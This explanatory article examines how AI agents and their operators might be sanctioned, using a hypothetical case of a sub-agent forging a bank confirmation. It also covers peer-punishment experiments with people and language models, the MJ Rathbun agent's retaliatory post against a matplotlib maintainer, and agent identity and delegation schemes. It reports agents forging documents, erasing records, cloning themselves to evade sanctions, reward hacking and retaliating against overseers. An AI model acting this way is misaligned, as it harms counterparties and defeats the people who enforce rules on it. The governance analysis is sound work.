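# Institutions for sanctioning AI agents and the people who run them

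## What does it mean to sanction an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through tools, accounts or other software with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to buy goods, write software and deal with customers. In July 2026 the internet company Cloudflare reported that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had grown by more than 1,700% (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). Some agents cause harm, and legal scholars, computer scientists and governments have proposed institutions to sanction agents, the people who run them or the companies that build them. A sanction is a cost or restriction imposed on a rule-breaker, such as damages, a fine, a suspension or loss of access.

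### A fraud over timber

A joinery with nine employees has an AI purchasing agent, which it set up on a model rented from a large AI company. It told the agent to keep the workshop stocked with oak at the lowest possible cost. The agent creates a sub-agent, a second agent for a single task, to negotiate with a timber supplier. The supplier wants payment before delivery, so the sub-agent sends it a forged bank confirmation for $40,000. The supplier ships the oak, and the joinery's software deletes the sub-agent as soon as the task closes. Nobody at the joinery asked for the forgery or saw it. Three weeks later, the supplier's bookkeeper notices that no money has arrived. By then the joinery has installed the oak in customers' kitchens and has $6,000 in the bank.

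The AI company is the developer because it built the model. The joinery is the operator because it deploys and runs the agent, and it is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. If the joinery had hired a purchasing service to run the agent, the service would be the operator and the joinery would still be the principal. The supplier is the counterparty, the party that deals with the agent. A counterparty can also be a bank, a website or another agent.

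Each possible target of a sanction presents a problem. The sub-agent no longer exists. The purchasing agent still runs, but it owns nothing and the supplier cannot sue it. The developer has money but has never heard of the supplier. The supplier can sue the joinery, but the joinery cannot pay in full and will argue that it could not have expected a forgery. That argument has some merit. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that few legal regimes hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and that the law of agency limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority.

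Other cases would be worse because the principal may be dead, abroad, hard to find or too poor to pay a judgment, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out. An agent can also keep running after its owner dies, or under owners who hide behind shell companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) predicts that these situations will become common.

### What a sanction is for

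"Sanction" is a broader term than "punishment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised 2026) describes legal punishment as a burden that also condemns, imposed on a supposed offender by a body claiming the authority to do so. A parking ticket burdens the driver without much condemnation, so philosophers call it a mere penalty. Here, "sanctions" includes punishments, mere penalties, and damages such as those a court might order the joinery to pay. The supplier decides for itself whether to sue for its $40,000, whereas a prosecution for fraud is a case between the whole political community and the defendant.

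Four purposes of sanctions matter most for agents: deterring further breaches, compensating the victim, incapacitating the offender (making further harm impossible or harder) and stating the norm (publicly declaring that the conduct was wrong). Of these, only deterrence requires the target to care about the penalty. Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) lists all four among the objectives of sentencing, along with rehabilitating offenders and promoting a sense of responsibility in them.

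| Purpose | In the timber case | Must the target care? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The joinery, its agent or others like them refrain from the next forgery | Yes | The penalty counts as a cost for whoever makes the next decision |
| Compensation | The supplier recovers its $40,000 | No | Someone has assets that a court can seize |
| Incapacitation | The joinery's bank blocks the agent, or someone switches it off | No | Someone controls the accounts, software or computers |
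| Stating the norm | A court declares the forged confirmation a fraud | No | Other people or agents learn of the decision |

Fines and prison deter people because people want to keep their money and their freedom. Kolt (2025) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not value either by default. A developer could build an agent that did, but an agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

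*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) argues that a penalty deters a machine only to the extent that it lowers the score its algorithm is designed to maximise. In one of the paper's examples, engineers were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to fly out when it neared the edge, because leaving was the quickest way back to the middle.

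Arbel and colleagues think an agent can be deterred without caring about money, because it already has a goal and changes its plan when one route becomes harder or blocked. A legal penalty can have the same effect if it impedes the goal and the agent learns of it while working. On this account, the joinery's agent would stop forging confirmations if forgeries reliably left the workshop without oak. If the joinery paid a fine out of some other budget, the agent would not change its plan.

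Even so, the penalty has to reach an agent that will act again. The sub-agent that committed the forgery in the timber case is gone, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes each new agent as starting from scratch, so information about the penalty won't reach the next sub-agent unless someone puts it into its instructions, memory or training. Some harm also doesn't come from a choice that a penalty could influence. If the sub-agent had misread a pending transfer as a completed one, the supplier would have lost the same oak through the sub-agent's incompetence. Kolt thinks incompetence is often the real problem with AI agents.

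*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also leaves open how well the threat of sanctions deters AI agents, because their motivations may differ markedly from those of people and companies. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, allows for both agents that respond to deterrence and agents that don't. It suspends a misbehaving agent's privileges, which limits the damage even if the agent is undeterred. At higher levels, it also notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

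People can still be deterred. A judgment against the joinery gives its owner a reason to supervise the next agent more closely, and one against the developer gives it a reason to build a model that forges less. Lemley and Casey doubt that such judgments always make sense, because the owner or designer may have done nothing wrong.

Compensation doesn't depend on the target's motives, but the target must have money. It has also been rare so far. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found compensation in 65 incidents (6.13%), and AI companies paid in 53 of those.

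Incapacitation works even on a machine that values nothing. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), a platform can reject an agent's outputs, choose it less often for valuable transactions, or exclude it for a fixed period. Lemley and Casey extend this to a "robot death penalty" and note that companies had already taken some misbehaving robots offline permanently. Some philosophers deny that incapacitation is an aim of punishment, but this matters little to a supplier that wants forgeries to stop.

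When a sanction is meant to state a norm, its audience matters more than the offender. Other firms learn from a public ruling what their purchasing agents may not do, and developers learn what to train against. The ruling may also give the supplier some satisfaction. Lemley and Casey mention legal scholar Christina Mulligan's half-joking proposal of a right to punch robots, and they distinguish that kind of satisfaction from the more precise signal that a legal remedy should send.

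### Retaliation and judgment

The supplier could punish the joinery without going to court. If the supplier sells through its own agent and that agent discovers the forgery, the agent might refuse the joinery's next order, double the price, or warn other timber sellers. This is peer punishment, in which one participant penalises another on its own judgement, accepting some loss itself. It is fast and works even where no court has jurisdiction. But the supplier's agent both provides the evidence and judges it, in a dispute where it has a stake. If an outsider forged the confirmation in the joinery's name, the joinery has nowhere to complain.

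An institutional sanction comes from a body with recognised authority that decides under known rules and lets the parties challenge the result. Courts and regulators are clear examples. A marketplace or payment network could also qualify if it published its rules and heard complaints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have claimed that one benefit of state punishment is that it may prevent private revenge by satisfying people who want to see wrongdoers suffer.

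The difference lies in who decides on the sanction, though peers may still carry it out. Medieval courts could declare a person an outlaw, which withdrew the law's protection and left private people free to punish them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this with an agent losing its registration, after which other agents must refuse to serve it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. An agent that observes a breach reports it. Once someone has verified the breach, each counterparty reduces the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, and restores it after the offender has made amends. The model is a band of hunters in which even the lowest-status members could sanction an accomplished hunter in ordinary dealings until the hunter rejoined the group. Nobody yet knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an AI agent's later behavior.

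### Five steps, and where agents strain them

To sanction anyone over the timber fraud, an institution has to detect the breach, attribute it, decide the case, carry out the sanction and hear any appeal.

Detection requires a record of what happened and somebody with a reason to look at it. Here a bookkeeper found the problem, because a missing payment is easy to spot. Had the sub-agent lied about a competing offer and talked the price down by 5%, the supplier might never have found out. Software also works fast enough that the purchasing agent could have sent forged confirmations to hundreds of other suppliers in the three weeks before anyone opened the ledger. Kolt expects monitoring capable agents to be costly for this reason, and adds that some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to evaluate even for someone who watches all of it. Researchers are exploring the use of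 AI agents as monitors, but these are open to the same faults as the agents they watch.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution as the assignment of causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. Attribution requires logs that link the act to an agent and the agent to a person. When several agents took part, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain afterwards, and some outcomes have no single point of failure because the behaviour arose only from the agents' interaction. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a victim can see everything an anonymous agent does and still have no defendant.

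Often the necessary evidence exists, but different parties hold it. The supplier has the forged message, the joinery may have the instructions that led to it, and the developer may have a record of the model's outputs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible from the attack traffic. Agent identifiers, which are verifiable labels that link an agent's actions to a record about it, are meant to provide one.

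Agents are also hard to tell apart. In an invented case by Arbel and colleagues, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, consults another company's model and hands work to small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because something in that chain used a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the log. Copies of one agent may share a goal or work against each other, and agents on rival companies' models may act as a unit. A single agent can change piece by piece, through new weights, instructions and memories, until it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. Inspecting an agent's internal workings cannot settle these questions, since nobody can yet reliably read its goals from them. Hadfield and colleagues add that agents can merge, and that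 a system for identifying them has to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds and for agents that last 20 years.

Arbel and colleagues note that everyone who deploys an agent risks liability, so even careful and honest users will, other things equal, prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace.

To decide the case, a tribunal needs a rule that applies, evidence, and a defendant whom the law recognises. Fraud usually depends on what someone knew and intended. The joinery's owner knew nothing, and the law has traditionally held that an AI agent lacks the legal personhood, intent and capacity for a crime. Kolt describes how to uncover what an agent "knows" as an open scientific question. Negligence is easier to fit, since the supplier could argue that the joinery should have required a human to approve payment documents. But a tribunal can consider negligence, like fraud, only after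 someone has tied the sub-agent to the joinery. Waiting for full evidence lets the purchasing agent keep buying for months, while suspending it on the first complaint may stop an innocent firm from getting wood.

To carry out a sanction, an enforcer needs something it can seize or disable, such as a bank balance, an account, a credential or a switch. A judge can order the joinery to pay, but Lemley and Casey point out that a machine cannot directly obey a court order that nobody has translated into code. Whoever translates the order must also choose the right target. Deleting one copy of the purchasing agent achieves nothing if another copy is running, while penalizing the whole model would affect every other customer's agents, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls "innocent". If the joinery had merged its purchasing agent with its delivery agent in the week after the fraud, suspending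 the merged agent would halt deliveries that had nothing to do with the forgery.

An agent may also escape a sanction by cloning itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can start another one free of its debts. People cannot easily change their bodies or their social ties, which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls "identity friction". Kolt also warns that shutdown may be impractical when an agent does high-stakes work, because the losses could be too great.

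An appeal requires notice, reasons, surviving evidence and a sanction that someone can undo. The joinery might want to show that an outsider had tricked the sub-agent with a false bank message, but it could not do so if the software had erased the sub-agent's logs along with the sub-agent. Records held elsewhere may be no safer. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify records of their own past behaviour where record-keeping infrastructure is weak. They also ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist for ever. Because agents are easy to copy, an operator can keep a full copy of a suspended agent, with its memory and instructions, and put it back to work if the appeal succeeds, although the joinery would still have lost the orders it could not fill in the meantime.

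## Why not let agents punish each other?

Peer punishment has advantages for agents that trade quickly, across borders and often for owners nobody can find. It doesn't need a state. It can also be fast: the supplier's agent could refuse to trade with the joinery within a second of discovering the forgery, whereas a lawsuit could take months. The punisher is also well informed, because whoever is owed money is usually the first to notice a missed payment.

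Economists have studied whether peer punishment works among people, mostly with the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns more by free-riding, which means keeping their own tokens and taking a share of everyone else's.

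### Punishment among people

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a second stage to the game, in which players saw one another's contributions and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so its contributor lost 0.6. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

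Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free-rider earns 44 tokens, compared with the 32 each player would have earned if all four had contributed everything. Three punishment points reduce the 44 to 30.8, so free-riding no longer pays. Those points cost the punishers three or four tokens in total.

A player who cared only about money would never spend tokens to punish others. Such a player would have even less reason to do so when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, since the punisher would almost certainly not meet the free-rider again. Many players punished anyway, and they punished most heavily those whose contributions were furthest below the group's standard. When players could not punish each other, between 53% and 75% of them contributed nothing in the final round. When they could, average contributions stayed between 50%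 and 95% of the endowment, and in groups that kept the same members, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the final round.

Fehr and Gächter argue that free-riding made cooperators angry enough to pay to punish it, which made the threat of punishment credible. An AI agent will punish only if its instructions or training lead it to. A purchasing agent told to minimise costs is more like the money-minded player of economic theory, who would consider punishing a stranger a waste.

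People will also move to a group where others can punish them. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people play 30 rounds in groups of twelve. At the start of each round, every player chose between a "sanctioning institution", whose members could reward and punish one another, and a community without either option. In the first round 37% chose the sanctioning institution, and in the last round 93% did. By then its members were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning 51.4 tokens per round, while members of the other community were contributing 3.2 and earning 41.9.

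*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues) reports a repeat of the experiment, run between 2019 and 2021 with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories reproduced the result in full. In Oxford only 64% of players ended up in the sanctioning institution, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than the other players.

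Despite its name, the sanctioning institution is a form of peer punishment. Nobody rules on whether a player has done wrong, no agreed rule sets the penalty, and a player who loses tokens cannot challenge the loss. Lo Iacono and colleagues call it peer sanctioning and leave its competition with centralised sanctioning to later research. The experiment therefore shows that people come to prefer a community with peer punishment to one with no punishment, but not that they would prefer it to one with a court.

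The benefits also took time. In the original experiment, members of the sanctioning institution earned less than the others before round five (36.7 tokens against 42.6) and more only afterwards. In Valencia the gain took more than ten rounds. People who expect to keep dealing with one another can wait that long, but a sub-agent created for a single purchase won't exist long enough to benefit.

### Revenge and punishment of the wrong people

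Both experiments protected punishers by shuffling the players on the screen every round, so someone who had lost tokens could not later single out the person responsible. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) removed part of that protection by letting players punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a game with no punishment. An earlier report on the experiment, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), describes players wasting their tokens in confrontations. Cooperation declined both in fixed groups and among strangers.

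More time may not solve the problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players can punish in a full range of ways, including revenge.

If every message an AI agent sends carries a verifiable identifier, a court can trace a forgery more easily, but the joinery's agent can also see which supplier warned the others about it. The agent could retaliate with false complaints about late deliveries, and the next supplier to receive a forgery might then keep quiet.

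Some players also punish the people who contribute most. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a game like Fehr and Gächter's, run in sixteen cities around the world. Groups of four played ten rounds, and a player could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player. In some cities, players rarely punished anyone who had contributed more than they had. In others, they punished higher contributors often enough to cancel much of the benefit of punishment. One explanation is revenge, since a free-rider who has lost tokens may guess that a high contributor took them.

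Such antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law. In these experiments, peer punishment worked best among people who already lived under a reasonably effective state, which is relevant to the claim that it doesn't need one.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Even when punishment hits the right target, somebody has to pay for it. Players who contribute to the pot but never punish are following the rule, but they benefit from its enforcement while leaving others to pay for it. This is called second-order free-riding. In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, only 22% of high contributors punished low contributors. In the replications, the share ranged from 16% in Zurich to 30% in Bologna.

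*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the game for language models in which the size of the problem is easy to calculate. Seven players each receive 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6. In the community with sanctions, each player has 20 more tokens to keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on punishment removes 3 from the target.

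Suppose all seven players have joined this community. A player who contributes 20 tokens gets back 20 × 1.6 / 7, or about 4.6, so a player gains about 15.4 by contributing nothing. Five punishment tokens remove 15, which leaves the free-rider slightly ahead, so it takes six to deter free-riding.

The six contributors could pay one token each. But if one holds back, the free-rider still makes a small profit, and the other five have spent their tokens without deterring anyone. One contributor could instead pay all six tokens. If the free-rider then starts contributing, everyone's return from the pot rises by 4.6 tokens per round, and the punisher recovers the six tokens during the second round. The other five contributors gain the same 4.6 tokens per round without paying, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to act.

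The group as a whole also loses tokens when players punish each other. One free-rider reduces the group's earnings by 12 tokens per round, because the 20 tokens kept back would have become 32 in the pot. Punishing that player destroys 24 tokens, of which the punishers spend 6 and the free-rider loses 18. The group gains only if the punishment prevents more than two further rounds of free-riding. A threat that everyone believes would avoid most of this loss, since nobody has to carry it out, but players have little reason to believe it if each punisher is waiting for another to act.

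In pool punishment, members pay a fee to a common enforcer before anyone has broken a rule, much as a town might pay a sheriff. In the game above, a fee of one token per player per round would cover the six tokens needed to deter one free-rider, with one left over. Over 15 rounds the group would pay 105 tokens, even if nobody broke the rule. Full cooperation over those rounds is worth 1,260 tokens more than universal free-riding, so the fee would take about 8% of the gain.

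*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared peer and pool punishment in a mathematical model where players tend to copy whoever is doing well. Peer punishers had an advantage when everybody cooperated, because they then paid nothing. But nobody could then tell them apart from cooperators who would never punish. With a pool, those cooperators are easy to identify at once because they have not paid the fee. Peer punishment did better when only free-riders faced punishment, but pool punishment did better when the enforcer also punished members who hadn't paid.

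Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) found that a similar condition holds for people in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*. Most participants chose pool punishment, despite its running cost, when it also applied to cooperators who did not help pay for enforcement.

Timber suppliers could fund such a pool with a small fee on every sale and use it to investigate forged payments. The accounts would show which suppliers had skipped the fee, even in months without fraud. The pool's decisions would count as institutional sanctions only if it had published rules and a way for the joinery to contest a finding, because a paid enforcer can be as arbitrary as an angry supplier.

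### How language models played the game

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their game between January and March 2025 with nine model configurations. Each configuration supplied all seven players for 15 rounds. In each round, the players first chose between a community with sanctions and one without. The prompts included the rules and a report of earlier rounds, but no goal. The table includes Gürerk and colleagues' results with human players for comparison.

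| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the community with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | Close to 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
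| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other four, and groups of o1-mini players eventually stopped contributing. In one round without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that others were unlikely to give more without a threat or an incentive, so keeping everything would maximise its own payoff. Yet it chose the community without sanctions 72% of the time. When the researchers changed the game's parameters and retold it as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the contrast between the two models largely persisted.

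Fear of punishment does little to explain the cooperation that occurred. GPT-4o earned the most of any model, 48.1 tokens per round, and punished almost nobody. All nine configurations gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people tend to punish more than they reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence.

The configuration most inclined to punish, o3-mini with high reasoning, earned only 37.0 tokens per round. Its players would each have had 40 by keeping everything and punishing no one. Rewards only move tokens between players, so the shortfall means punishment destroyed more tokens than cooperation created. This result comes from one run.

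These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the table is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. It also describes groups of identical models, whereas the joinery's agent and the supplier's agent might run on different models with opposing instructions.

Teo's June 2026 working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested punishment more directly by running the same game with and without it. The players were downloadable models from the Qwen 2.5 family, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. As in the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, four players met for ten rounds and could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Punishment had raised people's final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and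 2.32 tokens.

One possible reason is that the models hardly adjusted to what happened in the game. People contributed 0.91 tokens less with each round when they couldn't punish, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly. Punishment can deter only players who change their later choices in response, and Teo concludes that these models settle on a level of cooperation associated with the type of game and keep to it.

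The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters also chose poor targets, giving more punishment to players who contributed more. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors, as most people do. Revenge does not seem to explain the pattern, because the punishment a player received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. At two of the sizes, high contributors were already the main targets in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

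The result is less certain because the program that converted the models' written answers into numbers treated unreadable answers as zero punishment, so some intended punishments may never have reached their targets. Teo warns that the models' choice of targets changed with the wording as well as with model size. Qwen 2.5 is also no newer than the models in the 2025 study.

Larger models differ in at least one respect from the Qwen models, which almost never stopped cooperating in the last round when they knew that the game was about to end. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games. The rate of cooperation varied 48-fold between those models, and they did stop cooperating in the last round when they knew it was the last. If capable agents cooperate only while there is a next round, peers have little influence over an agent with one job to do, such as the sub-agent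 that forged the bank confirmation.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as facts, and that he knew of no earlier case of its kind outside a laboratory. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the episode to 11 February and records the agent's role as alleged.

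It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The operator said they supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words, including one after the attack telling it to "act more professional". Its instructions were to have strong opinions and not to stand down if it was right, but also not to be an "asshole".

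Activity records partly support the operator's story. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. No outsider has been able to verify the operator's claims or see a full log of the agent's activity.

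If the agent did act alone, this was the kind of counter-punishment that Nikiforakis studied. Shambaugh had enforced a rule, and the agent tried to punish him for it. The agent made the accusation, judged it and published the verdict, and Shambaugh had no one to appeal to. He published a reply within hours and thinks that his version prevailed. A maintainer with less time, or with a secret that the agent could find, might have accepted the code.

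In the laboratory games, every punishment token came out of the punisher's own earnings, which gave players a reason to punish sparingly. An agent can research a stranger and write a thousand words in minutes for very little money, and its operator may not notice the expense. Agents could therefore punish each other too much, whereas with people the worry has mostly been that too few would pay to punish.

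Retaliating in kind would have achieved little, because the agent, MJ Rathbun, had hardly any reputation to lose. Shambaugh contrasts the agent with the technology site Ars Technica, which covered the dispute with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica had a reputation to protect, and when readers complained, the reporter apologised and the site retracted the article. The agent also apologised, but it went on submitting code to other projects, and the attack stayed online. Its operator kept it running for six days after the post. It stopped its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, only after the operator had come forward and Shambaugh had asked for a shutdown.

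### Combining peers and institutions

Experiments with people cannot settle how AI agents would behave if they could punish each other. Human players punished out of anger, paid to do it and often changed their behavior when punished. The tested models mostly preferred rewards or punished the wrong players, and one agent apparently used its blog to attack a person for following a project's rules. A more informative experiment would put current agents from several developers in one market, let them find out who had punished them, and compare peer punishment with rulings by a common enforcer.

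A market can combine peer punishment with other sanctions. When the supplier's agent finds the forgery, it can reasonably refuse the joinery's next order at once. A seller usually needs no permission to turn down a customer, and if the agent has made a mistake, the joinery can buy its oak elsewhere. Warning every timber merchant in the country is more dangerous, because a false warning could put nine people out of work. Someone with no stake in the sale should decide whether to send one, after hearing the joinery's side.

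If the ruling goes against the joinery, the merchants' agents can enforce it by refusing the joinery's orders, much as private people once enforced rulings against outlaws. Fees from all the merchants can pay for the investigation, so the supplier that reports a forgery does not bear the whole cost. The enforcer can also keep the supplier's name from the other merchants and treat any retaliation by the joinery's agent as a separate breach.

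## How can an agent's action be traced to a responsible person?

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a link from an agent's action to a responsible human or organisation. They compare it to the "know your customer" rules that make banks tie transactions to identifiable people. Once a victim can link the action to a person or organisation, they can begin to ask whether anyone was at fault. Thick identity, which would single out the agent itself as a target for sanctions, is a separate problem.

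Scott Shambaugh lacked this link: he knew the name and GitHub account of the agent that attacked him, but not who ran it.

### Addresses, accounts and model names

One clue is the IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. But these addresses can change, and several users can share one, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. If an agent runs in a data centre, its address leads to the data centre, which may serve thousands of customers.

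An account is more useful for tracing an agent to a person if the company providing it checked the customer's identity, as banks must. Many websites ask only for an email address, so the account leads to a pseudonym. Agents also access services with access tokens, strings of characters that let software use an account without its password. Each token works at only one service, so it can't show that the same agent cheated both a shop and a bank. It also can't connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

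A model name is even less help in identifying the responsible person. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the household assistant and the defence contractor's network, the log records an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent", with a build number. Even if the name is accurate, it identifies a product with many users, one of whom is more likely to be the culprit than the company that makes Claude. The name may also be misleading. In one version of the story, someone tricks a GPT model into ignoring its safeguards, and the GPT model uses small open-source agents to lure an innocent Claude into the intrusion. Arbel and colleagues think such confusion will be common, because starting a new copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one.

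### What an agent identifier would contain

Chan and colleagues divide the missing infrastructure into three parts: identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links them to an agent or its actions. Certification lets somebody make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. An agent ID is a unique identifier that can include both the identity link and the certified claims. Each ID belongs to one instance of an agent, meaning a running copy with its own user, memory and tools, because copies of the same model can serve different people and behave differently.

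They compare identity binding to a car's number plate. Other drivers cannot read the owner's name from the plate, but a registry links the plate to the owner. An agent might need links to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

Attaching a person's name directly to everything an agent produces would be intrusive, and people could remove the labels. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. They leave open who should be able to request the name and which actions need to be linked to an agent, though linking every mouse click is probably infeasible.

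A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. Research that Chan and colleagues cite found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

### The workshop design

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry met to design infrastructure for AI agents. Hadfield and colleagues describe the identification system that came out of the meeting. Applied to the joinery, it would work as follows:

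1. The joinery registers its purchasing agent with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to the joinery as its principal.
2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID, which leads back to the joinery without displaying its name. "Pairwise" is a term from website logins, where it means that a user has a different identifier at each site, so that two sites can't match their records by comparing identifiers.
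3. The registry also stores an agent profile. This lists the agent's components (including the underlying model, its test results and its provider), its principal, what it may do and who authorised it. An industry can add other fields, such as the agent's goal.
4. When the agent approaches a supplier, the supplier decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile. A small order might need no check, while an order for $40,000 might justify asking about the agent's spending authority.
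5. If the agent causes harm, the supplier seeks the principal's name through legal process. A neutral third party can keep the sensitive data in escrow until then and release all or part of it.

Hadfield and colleagues would require more information for higher-risk activities, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. They also want the system to record an agent's genealogy, so that a copy or an offshoot remains linked to the original.

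The design needs no new law or government body, because companies could adopt it using existing and proposed standards. That makes it easier to start, but the checks are optional, and a supplier that skips them may have no identifier to take to the registry later. Cloudflare also made identification optional for agents when it announced cloudflare.pay, a readable name that shows a merchant which account an agent acts for. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, businesses can still refuse agents that don't identify themselves.

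### Passing authority from person to agent to sub-agent

A registry entry shows whom an agent works for, but the supplier also needs to know whether the agent may spend $40,000. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people give their agents signed credentials for this purpose. According to *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, such a credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and digital signatures.

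A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since.

Suppose the joinery had used such credentials:

| Who signs | Who receives the credential | What it permits | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joinery's owner | Purchasing agent | Buying timber, up to $50,000 per order | At the end of the year |
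| Purchasing agent | Sub-agent | Buying oak from one supplier, up to $40,000 | After 24 hours |

The second credential includes the sub-agent's public key, and the sub-agent signs its messages with the matching private key. The sub-agent presents both credentials to the supplier, whose software checks the signatures in order and confirms that the second credential permits nothing the first doesn't. If the purchasing agent had tried to let the sub-agent spend $60,000, the supplier could see that this exceeded the owner's limit and reject the order.

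*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft internet standard, also adopts the principle that each step should only be able to narrow authority. Many current systems instead use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them and usually carry a set of permissions fixed at issue. If an agent passes authority on, an outsider often can't verify that the next agent received no more than the first one had, and must rely on the company that issued the token to enforce the limit.

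### Tracing the forged confirmation

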